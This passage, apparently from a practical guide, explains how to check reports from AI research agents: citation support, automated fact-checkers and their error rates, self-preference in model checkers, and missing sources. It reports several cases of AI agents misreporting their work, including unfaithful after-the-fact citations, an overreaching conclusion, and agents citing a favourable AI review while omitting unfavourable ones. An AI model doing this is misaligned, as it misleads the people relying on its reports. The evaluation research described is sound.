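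The studies also tested different models. OpenAI's agent ran on o3 in the investment study and on GPT-5 in the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the PwC experiment, so the rates don't directly measure models released in late 2026. It would be unsafe to assume that newer models do better, though they may well. In PwC's test, the support rate fell from 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54 per cent for Opus 4.6, and from 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.4.

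A buyer comparing products therefore needs rates from one study, in which every product gets the same questions and dead links are counted the same way. The landlord can learn more about her report from her own sample than from any of these averages.

### Sentences without a citation

Many sentences in a report have no citation of their own. Some draw on a source cited a sentence or a paragraph earlier, while others have no source at all. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, includes a method for telling the two kinds apart.

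In one example, a report says that some solar cells have exceeded 45 per cent efficiency in laboratories, and cites a source. The next sentence, which attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductor materials, has no citation. Neither do the claims in the following paragraph that greater efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need and that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane.

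A language model identifies the earlier sentences that each uncited sentence depends on. The claims about layers and land depend on the one about efficiency, so they inherit its source. The hurricane claim depends on no earlier sentence, so it inherits none. The method then opens the inherited source and checks whether it supports the sentence. This method is more careful than PwC's rule, which assigns a citation by position alone.

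A sentence can inherit a source that doesn't support it. The page on laboratory efficiency may never mention land, in which case the second paragraph opens with the agent's own inference. Linking two sentences by mistake does limited harm, because the method still compares the inherited page with the sentence. Missing a link does more harm, because the method then never opens the page that would support the sentence.

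The automated version is useful but imperfect. Han and colleagues score it with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and reaches 100 when there are neither. With GPT-5 mini, the method scored 79 at separating claims it can check against a source from those it can't, 68 at sorting them into six finer types, and 87 at judging whether a source supported a claim. The whole evaluation costs about 50 cents to a dollar per report.

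The support test covers only sentences with a cited or inherited source, so it leaves out the hurricane claim, which may need checking most. Someone checking by hand should look back through the paragraph for the nearest relevant citation, then through earlier paragraphs, and open the source. If there is nothing to open, she should record "no source" and count the sentence as unsupported in her sample. If the sentence is decisive, she has to find evidence for it herself.

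### Citations added after the text was written

Anthropic's citation agent adds citations to a finished text, as other systems also do. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment by Saxena and colleagues (2025) in which human evaluators found hallucination in 41 per cent of cases when the model cited while writing and in 37 per cent when it added citations afterwards. On this evidence, adding citations afterwards isn't clearly worse, and citations need checking with either approach.

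When a model adds a citation after writing a sentence, a match between the cited page and the sentence doesn't show that the model used the page. Wallat and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful if the model used the page to write it. In the systems they tested, which searched for documents before answering, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful because the model had written from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match.

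In the heat-pump report, the agent could have written the federal tax credit figure from its training data, then searched for a matching page and found the installer's old blog. An agent that searches for a match is also less likely to cite a newer page that contradicts what it wrote.

The checker usually can't tell from the report which kind a citation is. She compares the sentence with the page the same way for both, but she shouldn't treat a match as proof that the agent's research led to the claim. For a claim about a price, a law or a programme that may have changed, she should also note the date on the cited page and look for a later page.

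## Checking whether the claims are true, with experts and automated checkers

A claim can match its cited page and still be false, as the tax-credit figure from the installer's old blog might be. Better evidence may contradict the page, or the agent may have cited the one source that supports its conclusion.

In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues discuss two medical examples from SciFact, a test set that labels scientific claims true or false according to the abstracts of papers. One claim is that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supports it, but newer studies with longer follow-up, including one from 2024, report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The findings don't strictly conflict, because the newer work also counts conditions such as high blood pressure, but someone deciding about treatment would want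 to know about both.

The other claim is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reports no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but it also reports that carriers of one rare mutation have an estimated 2.26 times the odds of the disease, with wide uncertainty. Geneticists generally treat CHEK2 as a breast cancer gene. An agent that copied only the first finding could cite this abstract in support of the false claim.

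### Beyond the cited page

Checking whether a claim is true takes longer than comparing it with one page, so the landlord starts with her 12 decisive claims. Suppose one of them is "The programme pays $3,000 for each heat pump," and the cited page supports it.

She first searches for evidence against the claim. Searching for the claim's own wording mostly returns pages that repeat it, so she adds words that a contradicting page would contain, such as "funds exhausted", "reduced" or "maximum per owner", and looks at the newest results first.

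She then goes back to the original record. Five blogs that give the same amount may have copied it from each other, so she follows their links to the programme's own rules. For a scientific claim, she would read the study instead of the press release and look for corrections and later reviews. Suppose the rules confirm the $3,000 but limit each owner to ten rebates.

That means redoing the calculation. Forty installations at $14,000 each cost $560,000. Ten rebates reduce the total to $530,000, or $13,250 per house, which is over her limit of $12,000. The report's figure of $11,000 was right only for the ten houses that get rebates, even though its arithmetic was correct and every number behind it had a source.

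A spreadsheet is safer than a chatbot for this step. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave 100 financial calculations to Mistral-7B, a small open model, and it got 29 right. Stronger models are much better at this, and GPT-5 got 49 of 50 problems right. But a spreadsheet also lets the next person see the working.

AI reviewers can also overlook numbers that contradict each other. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. When the models received only the text, Pixtral-Large found 36 per cent of the numerical contradictions and Qwen2.5-VL found 1 per cent. Neither found any of the reversed trends, where the text describes a rise as a fall or a fall as a rise. Instructing Pixtral-Large to verify the manuscript raised its overall detection rate to 25 per cent, from 14 or 18 per cent depending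 on whether it also received the figures. Newer models may do better, but a general request to "review this report" is a poor substitute for recalculating the numbers on which the conclusions depend.

### Experts checking reports in their own fields

Some claims need a specialist to check them, and *DeepFact* tested how well specialists do this. As experts, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in their fields, which included public health, education and control theory. Each expert wrote six research questions, and three research agents, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote reports on them. The expert then kept one report from each agent, choosing the three they felt most confident about checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so apparently only five experts contributed to it.

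In *DeepFact*, the experts judged about 40 sentences per report. They labeled a sentence "supported" only if sources established everything in it and no equally credible source contradicted any part. The label therefore means that the literature as a whole supports the sentence, not just the cited page. They labeled a sentence "unsupported" if the literature either contradicted it or left it unsettled.

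To measure the experts' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, including 120 in which they had planted an error. In one, they changed the estimated share of bacterial cells carrying an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In others, they swapped two studies' authors or turned one of several factors into the primary factor. The experts knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing.

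Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8 per cent). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent, because 120 were planted errors and only 23 were sound. Even if the experts rejected all 23 sound claims, the other 33 of their 56 mistakes must have been planted errors that they accepted. Their false-pass rate was therefore between 28 per cent (33 of 120) and 47 per cent (56 of 120).

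The experts then went through three rounds of auditing. In each round, they saw an automated checker's verdicts and reasons, and changed their own verdict only if the checker had the better evidence or argument. Each round used a stronger checker than the last.

| Round | Checker whose verdicts the experts saw | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
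| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The first audit produced about two-thirds of the total improvement in a third of the time the experts had spent working alone. Most of the disagreements had to be audited, though. In a replay of the data, auditing three-quarters of them in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5 per cent, while auditing only a quarter gave 76.2 per cent.

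### How often a checker misleads an expert

Huang and colleagues also tracked the verdicts on each hidden claim. The table gives the expert's first verdict, the checker's verdict and the expert's verdict after the audit. I have added the number of claims behind each percentage.

| Expert alone | Checker | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% (64) |
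| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% (32) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% (19) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% (16) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% (8) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% (4) |

The rows that end in a correct verdict add up to 115 of the 143 claims, or 80.4 per cent, which matches the first audit. No expert abandoned a correct verdict or corrected a wrong one when the checker agreed with it.

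On four claims, 2.8 per cent of the total, an expert who had been right switched to the checker's wrong answer. This could happen only on the 23 claims where the expert had been right and the checker wrong, and the four make up 17 per cent of those. When the checker was right and the expert wrong, the expert accepted the correction on 32 of 40 claims.

These experts resisted bad advice better than the participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, who accepted about 60 per cent of wrong answers that came with an AI explanation. One likely reason is that the experts had reached their own verdicts first. The researchers had also warned the experts that they and the checker both made mistakes. Readers can likewise write down their own verdict before looking at the checker's.

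The expert and the checker made the same error on 16 claims, which account for most of the errors that remained. An audit that looks only at their disagreements will miss these claims.

The study had no control group that only reread the claims, so some of the improvement may come from rereading. The experts corrected none of the 16 errors they shared with the checker, which is some evidence against this, but they may not have carefully reread claims on which the checker agreed with them.

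Planted errors also don't fully reproduce the errors that agents make. The researchers altered sentences from real reports, so the correct version was usually available to find. An agent's own error may be that it missed a later study, which is harder to notice. Excluding the planted errors, 27 per cent of the sentences in the test set were unsupported. The rate across whole reports is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately sampled important and doubtful sentences.

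The choice of expert matters too. In a pilot, a PhD-level specialist in one branch of language-model research checked a report on a neighbouring branch more slowly and less reliably. Second annotators often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without improving accuracy. Professors tended to know less about the fine details than current PhD students. So one expert who has recently worked on the exact question may provide more assurance than two who agree but haven't worked on it.

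### How an automated checker tests a claim

DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, works rather like a small research agent that investigates a single sentence, such as the landlord's "The programme is open until December."

It reads the whole report to find out which programme and year the sentence refers to. It then writes up to five search queries, retrieves documents through Google and has a cheaper model summarise them. Because a summary might omit the closing date, it uses follow-up questions to look in each document for the details that matter to the claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can run a second round of searches. Finally, it gives a verdict with reasons.

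Earlier checkers read less. SAFE (2024) splits a sentence into small facts, searches Google for each one and judges it from the snippets in the results. This works for a fact such as a person's birthplace, which often appears in a single line. But a claim in a research report may depend on a condition several pages into a document, and a snippet is unlikely to contain both the claim and the condition.

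With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4 per cent of the test claims correctly, compared with 55.9 per cent for SAFE. Three other snippet-based checkers scored between 52.5 and 58.5 per cent. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a checker, scored 69.1 per cent, and a larger search budget didn't improve its score.

Part of SAFE's poor result may come from the scoring. Huang and colleagues marked a sentence unsupported if SAFE rejected any one of the claims in it. If a checker wrongly rejects 15 per cent of true claims, a sentence with five true claims will be marked unsupported 56 per cent of the time.

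The labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Except for the hidden claims, each claim's label is the verdict the experts held after the third audit, and in two of the three rounds they read DeepFact-Eval's arguments. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can tune a test to the habits of the checkers involved, and they plan to have experts re-audit theirs from time to time.

They also tried the checker on three older test sets, which avoids this problem. On SciFact it agreed with 84.6 per cent of the labels. After reviewing the disagreements, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7 per cent, partly by extrapolating from ten cases in which experts could reach a decision. On ExpertQA it disagreed with 45 per cent of the labels, and experts who reviewed 30 of those disagreements without seeing either verdict sided with the checker in 28. Some of the old labels are clearly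 wrong. But the researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so the review could raise the accuracy estimates but not lower them. Cases in which the checker agreed with a wrong label still counted as correct.

### What gets past the checker, and at what price

To learn how many bad sentences the checker accepts, the landlord needs two published figures besides its accuracy of 83.4 per cent. Recall is the share of supported claims that the checker passed, which was 88.2 per cent. Precision is the share of passed claims that were supported, which was 85.7 per cent.

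The published figures imply that the checker passed between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims. The test set has 621 claims, of which 120 contain planted errors. Of the other 501, 27 per cent, or about 135, are also unsupported, which makes 255 unsupported claims and 366 supported ones. The checker passed 88.2 per cent of the supported claims, or about 323. These are 85.7 per cent of everything it passed, so it passed about 377 claims in total, including 54 unsupported ones. Its false-pass rate is 54/255, or 21 per cent. The published figures aren't fully consistent, and calculating from the accuracy instead of the counts gives 25 per cent.

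Suppose that 20 of the 200 sentences in the landlord's report are unsupported and that the same rates apply. The checker would pass 4 or 5 of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flag about 21 of the 180 supported ones (11.8 per cent). The next table applies the same calculation to other checkers, all running on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported sentences passed, of 20 | Sound sentences flagged, of 180 | Cost for 200 sentences |
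|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 4 or 5 | 21 | $232 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | 8 or 9 | 20 | $42 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 14 to 16 | 2 | $36 |
| SAFE | 55.9% | About 4 | 107 | Negligible |

SAFE lets through no more bad sentences than DeepFact-Eval, but its accuracy is low because it flags more than half of the sound ones, usually after finding no evidence in the snippets. GPT-Researcher tends to accept a claim when it finds pages on the same topic, so it passes about three-quarters of the unsupported sentences. A landlord who used it would see very few warnings and might conclude that the report was excellent.

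Checking one claim with DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16, or $232 for the whole report. The cheaper version checks related claims together for $0.21 each. It saves $190 but lets through about four more unsupported sentences, so the full version costs a little under $50 for each extra error it catches. These costs are for GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices. When Huang and colleagues ran the full version on GPT-5, accuracy rose to 87.2 per cent, but by the same calculation 18 to 20 per cent of unsupported claims still passed.

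The full check would flag about 36 sentences, and more than half of them would be sound, so the landlord shouldn't delete a sentence just because the checker flagged it. At six minutes each, she could review them all in under four hours, though settling a disputed claim may take longer. About 3 per cent of the sentences that passed would still be unsupported, compared with 10 per cent before the check.

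That improvement is useful for background sentences but isn't enough for decisive claims, because a false claim still has at least a one in five chance of passing. Running the checker on the 12 decisive claims costs about $14, and she can use it as a second opinion after checking them herself.

### Right, Wrong and Unknown

*DeepFact* combines contradicted and unsettled claims when it scores a checker, while *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them. Its checker divides a report into sections, picks out statements about things such as numbers, dates, events and people, and searches the web for evidence on each one, whether or not the report cites a source. It labels a statement "Right" if the evidence supports it, "Wrong" if the evidence contradicts it and "Unknown" if it can't find enough evidence.

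Wang and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of nine research agents between August and November 2025 and ran the checker on them. Results for six of the nine agents appear below, with the average counts per report converted to percentages.

| Research agent | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Gemini | 87 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
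| DeepSeek | 25 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude | 57 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

Every agent had more Unknown statements than Wrong ones, so if 76 per cent of a report's statements are Right, it doesn't follow that the other 24 per cent are false. DeepSeek had a larger share of Wrong statements than Gemini, although Wang and colleagues praise DeepSeek for avoiding false claims because its reports averaged only 1.8 Wrong statements, the fewest of any agent. Its reports were also by far the shortest.

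Claims marked Wrong and claims marked Unknown call for different work. If the checker marks the rebate amount Wrong, the landlord can open the contradicting page and see which source is right. If it marks the amount Unknown, the utility may not publish the figure, and she may have to phone. She can often cut an Unknown background sentence from the report, but she can't cut an Unknown claim that her decision depends on without reconsidering the decision.

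The evidence for the checker's accuracy is limited. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the checker agreed with them on 73 per cent. Wang and colleagues counted Wrong and Unknown as one category in calculating this figure, so it doesn't show how well the checker tells the two apart. They also reviewed 20 disagreements and found the checker right in 70 per cent. But the reviewer had help from GPT-5.2, and the checker ran on GPT-5-mini. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the review was biased towards the checker.

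### When the writer and the checker share an error

A checker built on the same model as the research agent might accept the agent's mistakes as correct. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient each model was and how hard its errors were to spot.

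When checking answers, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it had produced the answer itself. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

Solving the problem again from scratch didn't help much, because a model that answered the same question without seeing its earlier wrong answer gave the same or a compatible answer 79 per cent of the time. A second run that agrees with the first is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

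Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model identified what would distinguish the original answer from a rival one, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. In a trial, this caught 23.9 per cent of the errors that the ordinary check had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1 per cent of the correct answers. For the heat-pump report, a similar check would replace "Is it true that rented houses qualify?" with "Must the owner live in the house to receive the rebate?" The technique may not work as well for text, and the size of the own-error effect probably differs in large models that can search the web.

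Using a different model doesn't help if it reads the same faulty evidence. Rajpurohit and colleagues changed one figure in the evidence that a model used to answer questions about company filings. A check against that same evidence caught 35 per cent of the resulting errors, while a check against the original passage caught 77 per cent. With a different model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, the rates were 68 and 90 per cent. The 77 and 90 per cent rates are best-case results, because the check received the correct passage and didn't have to find it.

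After the change, the model's accuracy fell from 50 per cent to zero, but its repeated answers agreed with each other about as much as before, so asking it several times did not reveal the drop. In a live test of the whole system, it answered a question about the chipmaker Nvidia with sample figures for its rival AMD, labelled as Nvidia's. The system's automatic check approved the answer because every number matched the notes.

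A checker that runs its own searches avoids bad notes, but it may still find the same bad pages as the writer. Both DeepFact-Eval and Wang and colleagues' checker use Google results. If a search for the rebate returns the same outdated blogs to the writer and the checker, the checker may confirm the wrong amount. Nobody seems to have measured how often a shared search index causes this.

In *DeepFact*, models from the same three families wrote the research reports and powered versions of the checker. The study could therefore have directly tested the effect of sharing a model, but its results table gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether the Gemini checker was lenient towards Gemini's reports. The study did find that having one automated checker audit another's verdicts gave more accurate results than the audited checker alone in every pairing, even though all of them ran on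 OpenAI's models. This suggests that a second checker can improve accuracy without being fully independent.

Better research agents may also make checking harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers and found that wrong answers from stronger writers were harder to detect. Weak writers contradicted themselves more often, which made their errors easier to detect. A false-pass rate measured on older reports could therefore be too low for newer ones, unless the checker has improved too.

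The landlord can reduce the overlap by using a checker from another company and giving it the sentence and the report's question, but not the agent's notes. For the decisive claims, the programme's rules are a more independent source than any second model.

### When the expert has already done the research

The automated checkers above judge one sentence at a time, so they can miss a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied entirely on experts instead. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 work on each. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model credits per question, and could run experiments as well as read the literature. The original authors, who had spent months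 on the same questions, then reviewed the resulting papers.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had looked for signals inside a model that would show when its data had changed. After a few attempts failed, it concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to strengthen their conclusions. A checker that only confirmed the reported results would not have caught the faulty conclusion.

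The agents also had AI reviewers. One saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but listed the most serious ones among minor complaints and usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts firmly rejected. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Anyone who receives a report with a favourable AI review should ask how many other reviews there were.

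Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, although a further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses. Producing original research is harder than summarising what others have found, so the two rejections are weak evidence about the error rate of an ordinary research report.

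The landlord's closest equivalent to an original author is someone who recently made the same decision, such as another owner who replaced the furnaces in dozens of rented houses. An installer knows the costs but has a financial interest in the answer. She should ask for the other owner's conclusion before showing them the report, so that they don't just agree with it. The other owner may already know that the programme limits each owner to ten rebates.

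## Checking what the report left out and how it chose its sources

With only ten rebates, the heat pumps cost the landlord $13,250 per house, so she decides not to buy. Suppose the city also pays owners $2,000 per house through a second programme that the report never mentions. Her cost would fall to $11,250, under her limit of $12,000, and she should buy. She could check all 200 sentences in the report and find each one true and supported without learning about the second programme.

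A report that omits evidence can even look cautious. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of AI systems that judge research agents, includes a passage about whether a more stimulating environment reduces inflammation in ageing mice. The original passage described a review and an experiment that both reported lower levels of inflammatory proteins. The researchers deleted both findings and left a remark that the search had mostly returned studies of normal ageing. The shortened passage is still plausible, and a reader cannot tell from it that the agent had found stronger evidence.

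Often the missing evidence is all on one side, as in the one-sided answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted.

### How many known sources agents find

To measure coverage, researchers need a list of relevant sources that someone else has compiled. They usually take it from an expert survey or from a systematic review, in which reviewers follow a written search plan and screen every study against fixed criteria.

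*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven commercial research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models and counted how many of the surveys' 3,815 papers the agents found. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) had two open-source research agents search a fixed collection of about 140,000 articles for the studies included in 86 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took questions from 20 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. It tested chatbots with ordinary web search, but not the companies' research products.

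| System | Source of the list | Share of the list found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 72 surveys | 20.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 72 surveys | 15.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 72 surveys | 6.6% |
| GPT-Researcher | 86 meta-analyses | 30.3% |
| Open Deep Research | 86 meta-analyses | 27.2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), ordinary chat | 20 Cochrane reviews | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, ordinary chat | 20 Cochrane reviews | 37.0% |
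| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary chat | 20 Cochrane reviews | 17.3% |

The chatbots' higher scores don't show that ordinary chatbots are better than research agents at finding sources. A Cochrane review covers a narrow question and included 22 studies on average, and the chatbots were asked to list individual studies. The surveys cover broad topics and cite 53 papers each, some of which another expert might have left out. When the *TaxoBench* team tried three newer agents, the best found 25.1 per cent of the cited papers, mainly because the newer agents listed more papers.

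Smaller comparisons give similar results. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, a study on dental implants, ChatGPT's research agent found 11 of 23 relevant studies in 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* found that Elicit retrieved 26 of the 106 studies in four glaucoma reviews. Elicit found half of the studies for one review but only 2 of 32 for another. In cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports that 26 of the 59 references in four human reviews did not turn up in any of five tools, including the medical database PubMed.

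The human lists are imperfect too. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, two information specialists repeated the database searches from ten reviews. In about half of the searches, the number of records they retrieved differed from the original by more than 10 per cent. Elicit also found eligible studies that the original authors had missed in all four cases examined in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. So a source may be relevant even if it isn't on the experts' list. But small flaws in the list can't explain why an agent misses most of it.

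### Whether the omissions change the answer

Xie and colleagues checked whether each system's conclusion had the same direction (positive, negative or mixed) as that of the published meta-analysis. GPT-Researcher's conclusions matched 52 per cent of the time and Open Deep Research's 51 per cent.

Finding more of the studies didn't reliably help. A simpler system, which gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 200 search results at once, listed 51 per cent of the known articles, almost twice as many as Open Deep Research, but matched the direction only as often. A mismatch isn't always a reversal, because the "mixed" category includes reviews that found no effect. These systems often reach different answers from the experts, but the test can't show how many of the differences come from missing studies.

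A more direct experiment changed only the order in which an agent saw the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connected the public Open Deep Research agent to fixed sets of documents for and against 36 claims. The search tool ranked supporting documents first in one condition and opposing documents first in the other. The researchers scored each document from −1 (against) to 1 (for) and averaged the scores of the documents the agent read.

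After two documents, the average scores in the two conditions differed by 0.58. In 49 per cent of runs, the documents the agent read pointed in a different direction (for, against or neutral) from the full set. The early reading also affected later searches, and by the fourth round 64 per cent of the paired runs used different queries. A report on such a run could accurately summarise everything the agent read and still mislead. However, the scores describe the documents, not the agent's written conclusions. The effect of order was also smaller on medical questions, at 0.24 after four searches.

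Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction. It predicts the direction of every available document, including those the agent never opened, then adjusts the predictions using the documents the agent did read, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to choose. The full method cut the error by 60 per cent, but the prediction alone cut it by 58 per cent, so the adjustment added little in this test. Someone with only the finished report can't use the method, because it requires the full set of documents and the agent's probability of choosing each one.

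### How an agent ends up with its sources

The agent has often already found what the report leaves out. For every 100 known articles, GPT-Researcher's searches returned 72 and its reports listed 30. When Xie and colleagues put the known articles at the top of the search results, the reports listed 49. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 and a specialised program rank abstracts for Cochrane reviews, and both ranked some of the included studies so low that a person who stopped reading early would miss them.

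An agent also seems to prefer prominent sources. Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a chatbot citing a trial rose by 50 per cent with each doubling of the trial's size. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots with web search cited between 1.7 and 34 per cent of the results they retrieved in real use, and that the cited pages came from higher-ranked sites. The study treats a site's rank as a sign of authority. A small utility's website would probably rank low, even though the utility sets the rebate.

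No single site dominates the citations in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). Wikipedia received 3.6 per cent, PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical papers) 3.3 per cent, the publisher site ScienceDirect 2.1 per cent and Reddit 1.6 per cent. Several climate agencies also appear in the top ten, so the questions were evidently disproportionately about climate. The mix changes when the question is about something for sale. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), the websites of a client company and its competitors received about a quarter of citations in one data set and half in another. A report on heat pumps may depend heavily on the websites of companies that sell them, some of which write pages for AI systems to cite.

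Assistants also differ in the language of the sites they cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of the sites cited by Qwen, a Chinese assistant, had Chinese titles, while 76 per cent of those cited by ChatGPT had English ones. Someone using ChatGPT to research a Chinese supplier should therefore also search separately in Chinese. The paper also reports that Wenxin, another Chinese assistant, took 20 per cent of its citations from a single site, Baijiahao.

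Paywalls had no clear effect on which studies the chatbots named. In Liu and colleagues' data, 56 per cent of the studies that the chatbots found were free to read, compared with 45 per cent of those they missed, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 57 per cent of the articles in Xie and colleagues' collection had free full text in PubMed Central, but a chatbot can name a study after reading only its abstract, which is usually free. A paywall may therefore limit what an agent learns from a study more than it affects whether the agent cites it.

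Some websites also block automated visitors, as they did with Rao and colleagues' link checker. If the utility's site blocks an agent, the agent may cite an installer's summary of the rebate instead. The reader would see only a weak source and wouldn't know that the agent couldn't open a better one.

### Searching for what is missing

Before she opens the report, the landlord can write down a few sources that any good answer should use, such as the utility's rebate page and the state's list of programmes. If the report lacks one of them, she has found a gap, but she learns less if it has them all, because the sources she already knows are probably the easiest to find. She should include at least one obscure source, perhaps a recent city council decision.

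In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, specialists in eye disease found that research agents included the field's landmark papers inconsistently, so they put a list of essential papers in the prompt. This can improve the report, but a reader can no longer use those papers to test whether the agent finds important sources. The landlord could give the agent some of the sources she knows and keep the rest to check the report.

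She then runs her own search in different words, perhaps changing "heat pump rebate for landlords" to "electrification incentive for income property". *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) shows how much wording can matter. The researchers had a language model write PubMed searches for 81 systematic reviews, and the searches found an average of 62 per cent of the included studies. When the researchers changed how the model broke each question into search concepts, the average rose to 87 per cent, and the number of searches that found nothing relevant fell from 18 to 3.

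She should also use a different search engine from the agent's, if she can find out which one it used. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that only 25 per cent of the 100 sites most cited by OpenAI's search-equipped GPT were also in the top 100 of Google's ordinary results. For Google's own AI summaries, the figure was 68 per cent.

A few extra searches will often show whether coverage is poor. For *Modular literature review*, researchers ran 29 more searches after finishing a large health review. These produced 25 records, four of which were relevant and had probably been missed. A screener had rejected one by mistake, and another didn't mention the outcome of interest in its abstract. The researchers also asked a panel of experts what was missing, which is an easy check for anyone who knows a specialist.

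Finally, the landlord searches for support for the opposite conclusion. If the report advises against heat pumps, she looks for owners of rented houses who installed them and were satisfied, and for the advocates' strongest arguments. She can also ask the agent why a landlord should replace gas furnaces and, in a separate run, why one should keep them. Both reports will probably be one-sided, so she ignores their recommendations and checks them only for important sources that the original report lacks.

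If she finds one, adding it herself is safer than asking the agent for a new version. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how research agents revise their own reports, and coverage fell after the first revision under every kind of feedback. An agent that adds the city's programme may drop something else, so she would need to compare the two versions.

### Tracing citations to one origin

Suppose 12 of the report's 60 pages state that heat pumps cut heating bills by 30 per cent. The landlord follows each page's links back as far as they go. Nine lead to the same press release from a manufacturer that sells heat pumps, two lead to the same university study, and one gives no source. The 12 pages therefore provide only two known sources for the claim.

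Medical researchers have the same problem when several reviews include the same trials. *Glucosamine for knee osteoarthritis*, a review of reviews, used a measure called the corrected covered area to account for this. If *c* reviews contain *r* different trials, and their lists have *N* entries in total, the measure is

(*N* − *r*) / (*r* × *c* − *r*)

The corrected covered area measures how much reviews overlap in the trials they include. It is 0 when no trial appears in more than one review and 1 when every review includes every trial. Three reviews that list 22 trials in total, 10 of them different, would score (22 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.6. A report that cites all three as separate confirmations counts much of its evidence more than once.

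### Estimating how much is still missing

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many relevant sources neither one found. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant sources and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The first search found 24 of the second's 30, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all the relevant sources, there are 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 in total. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four are missing.

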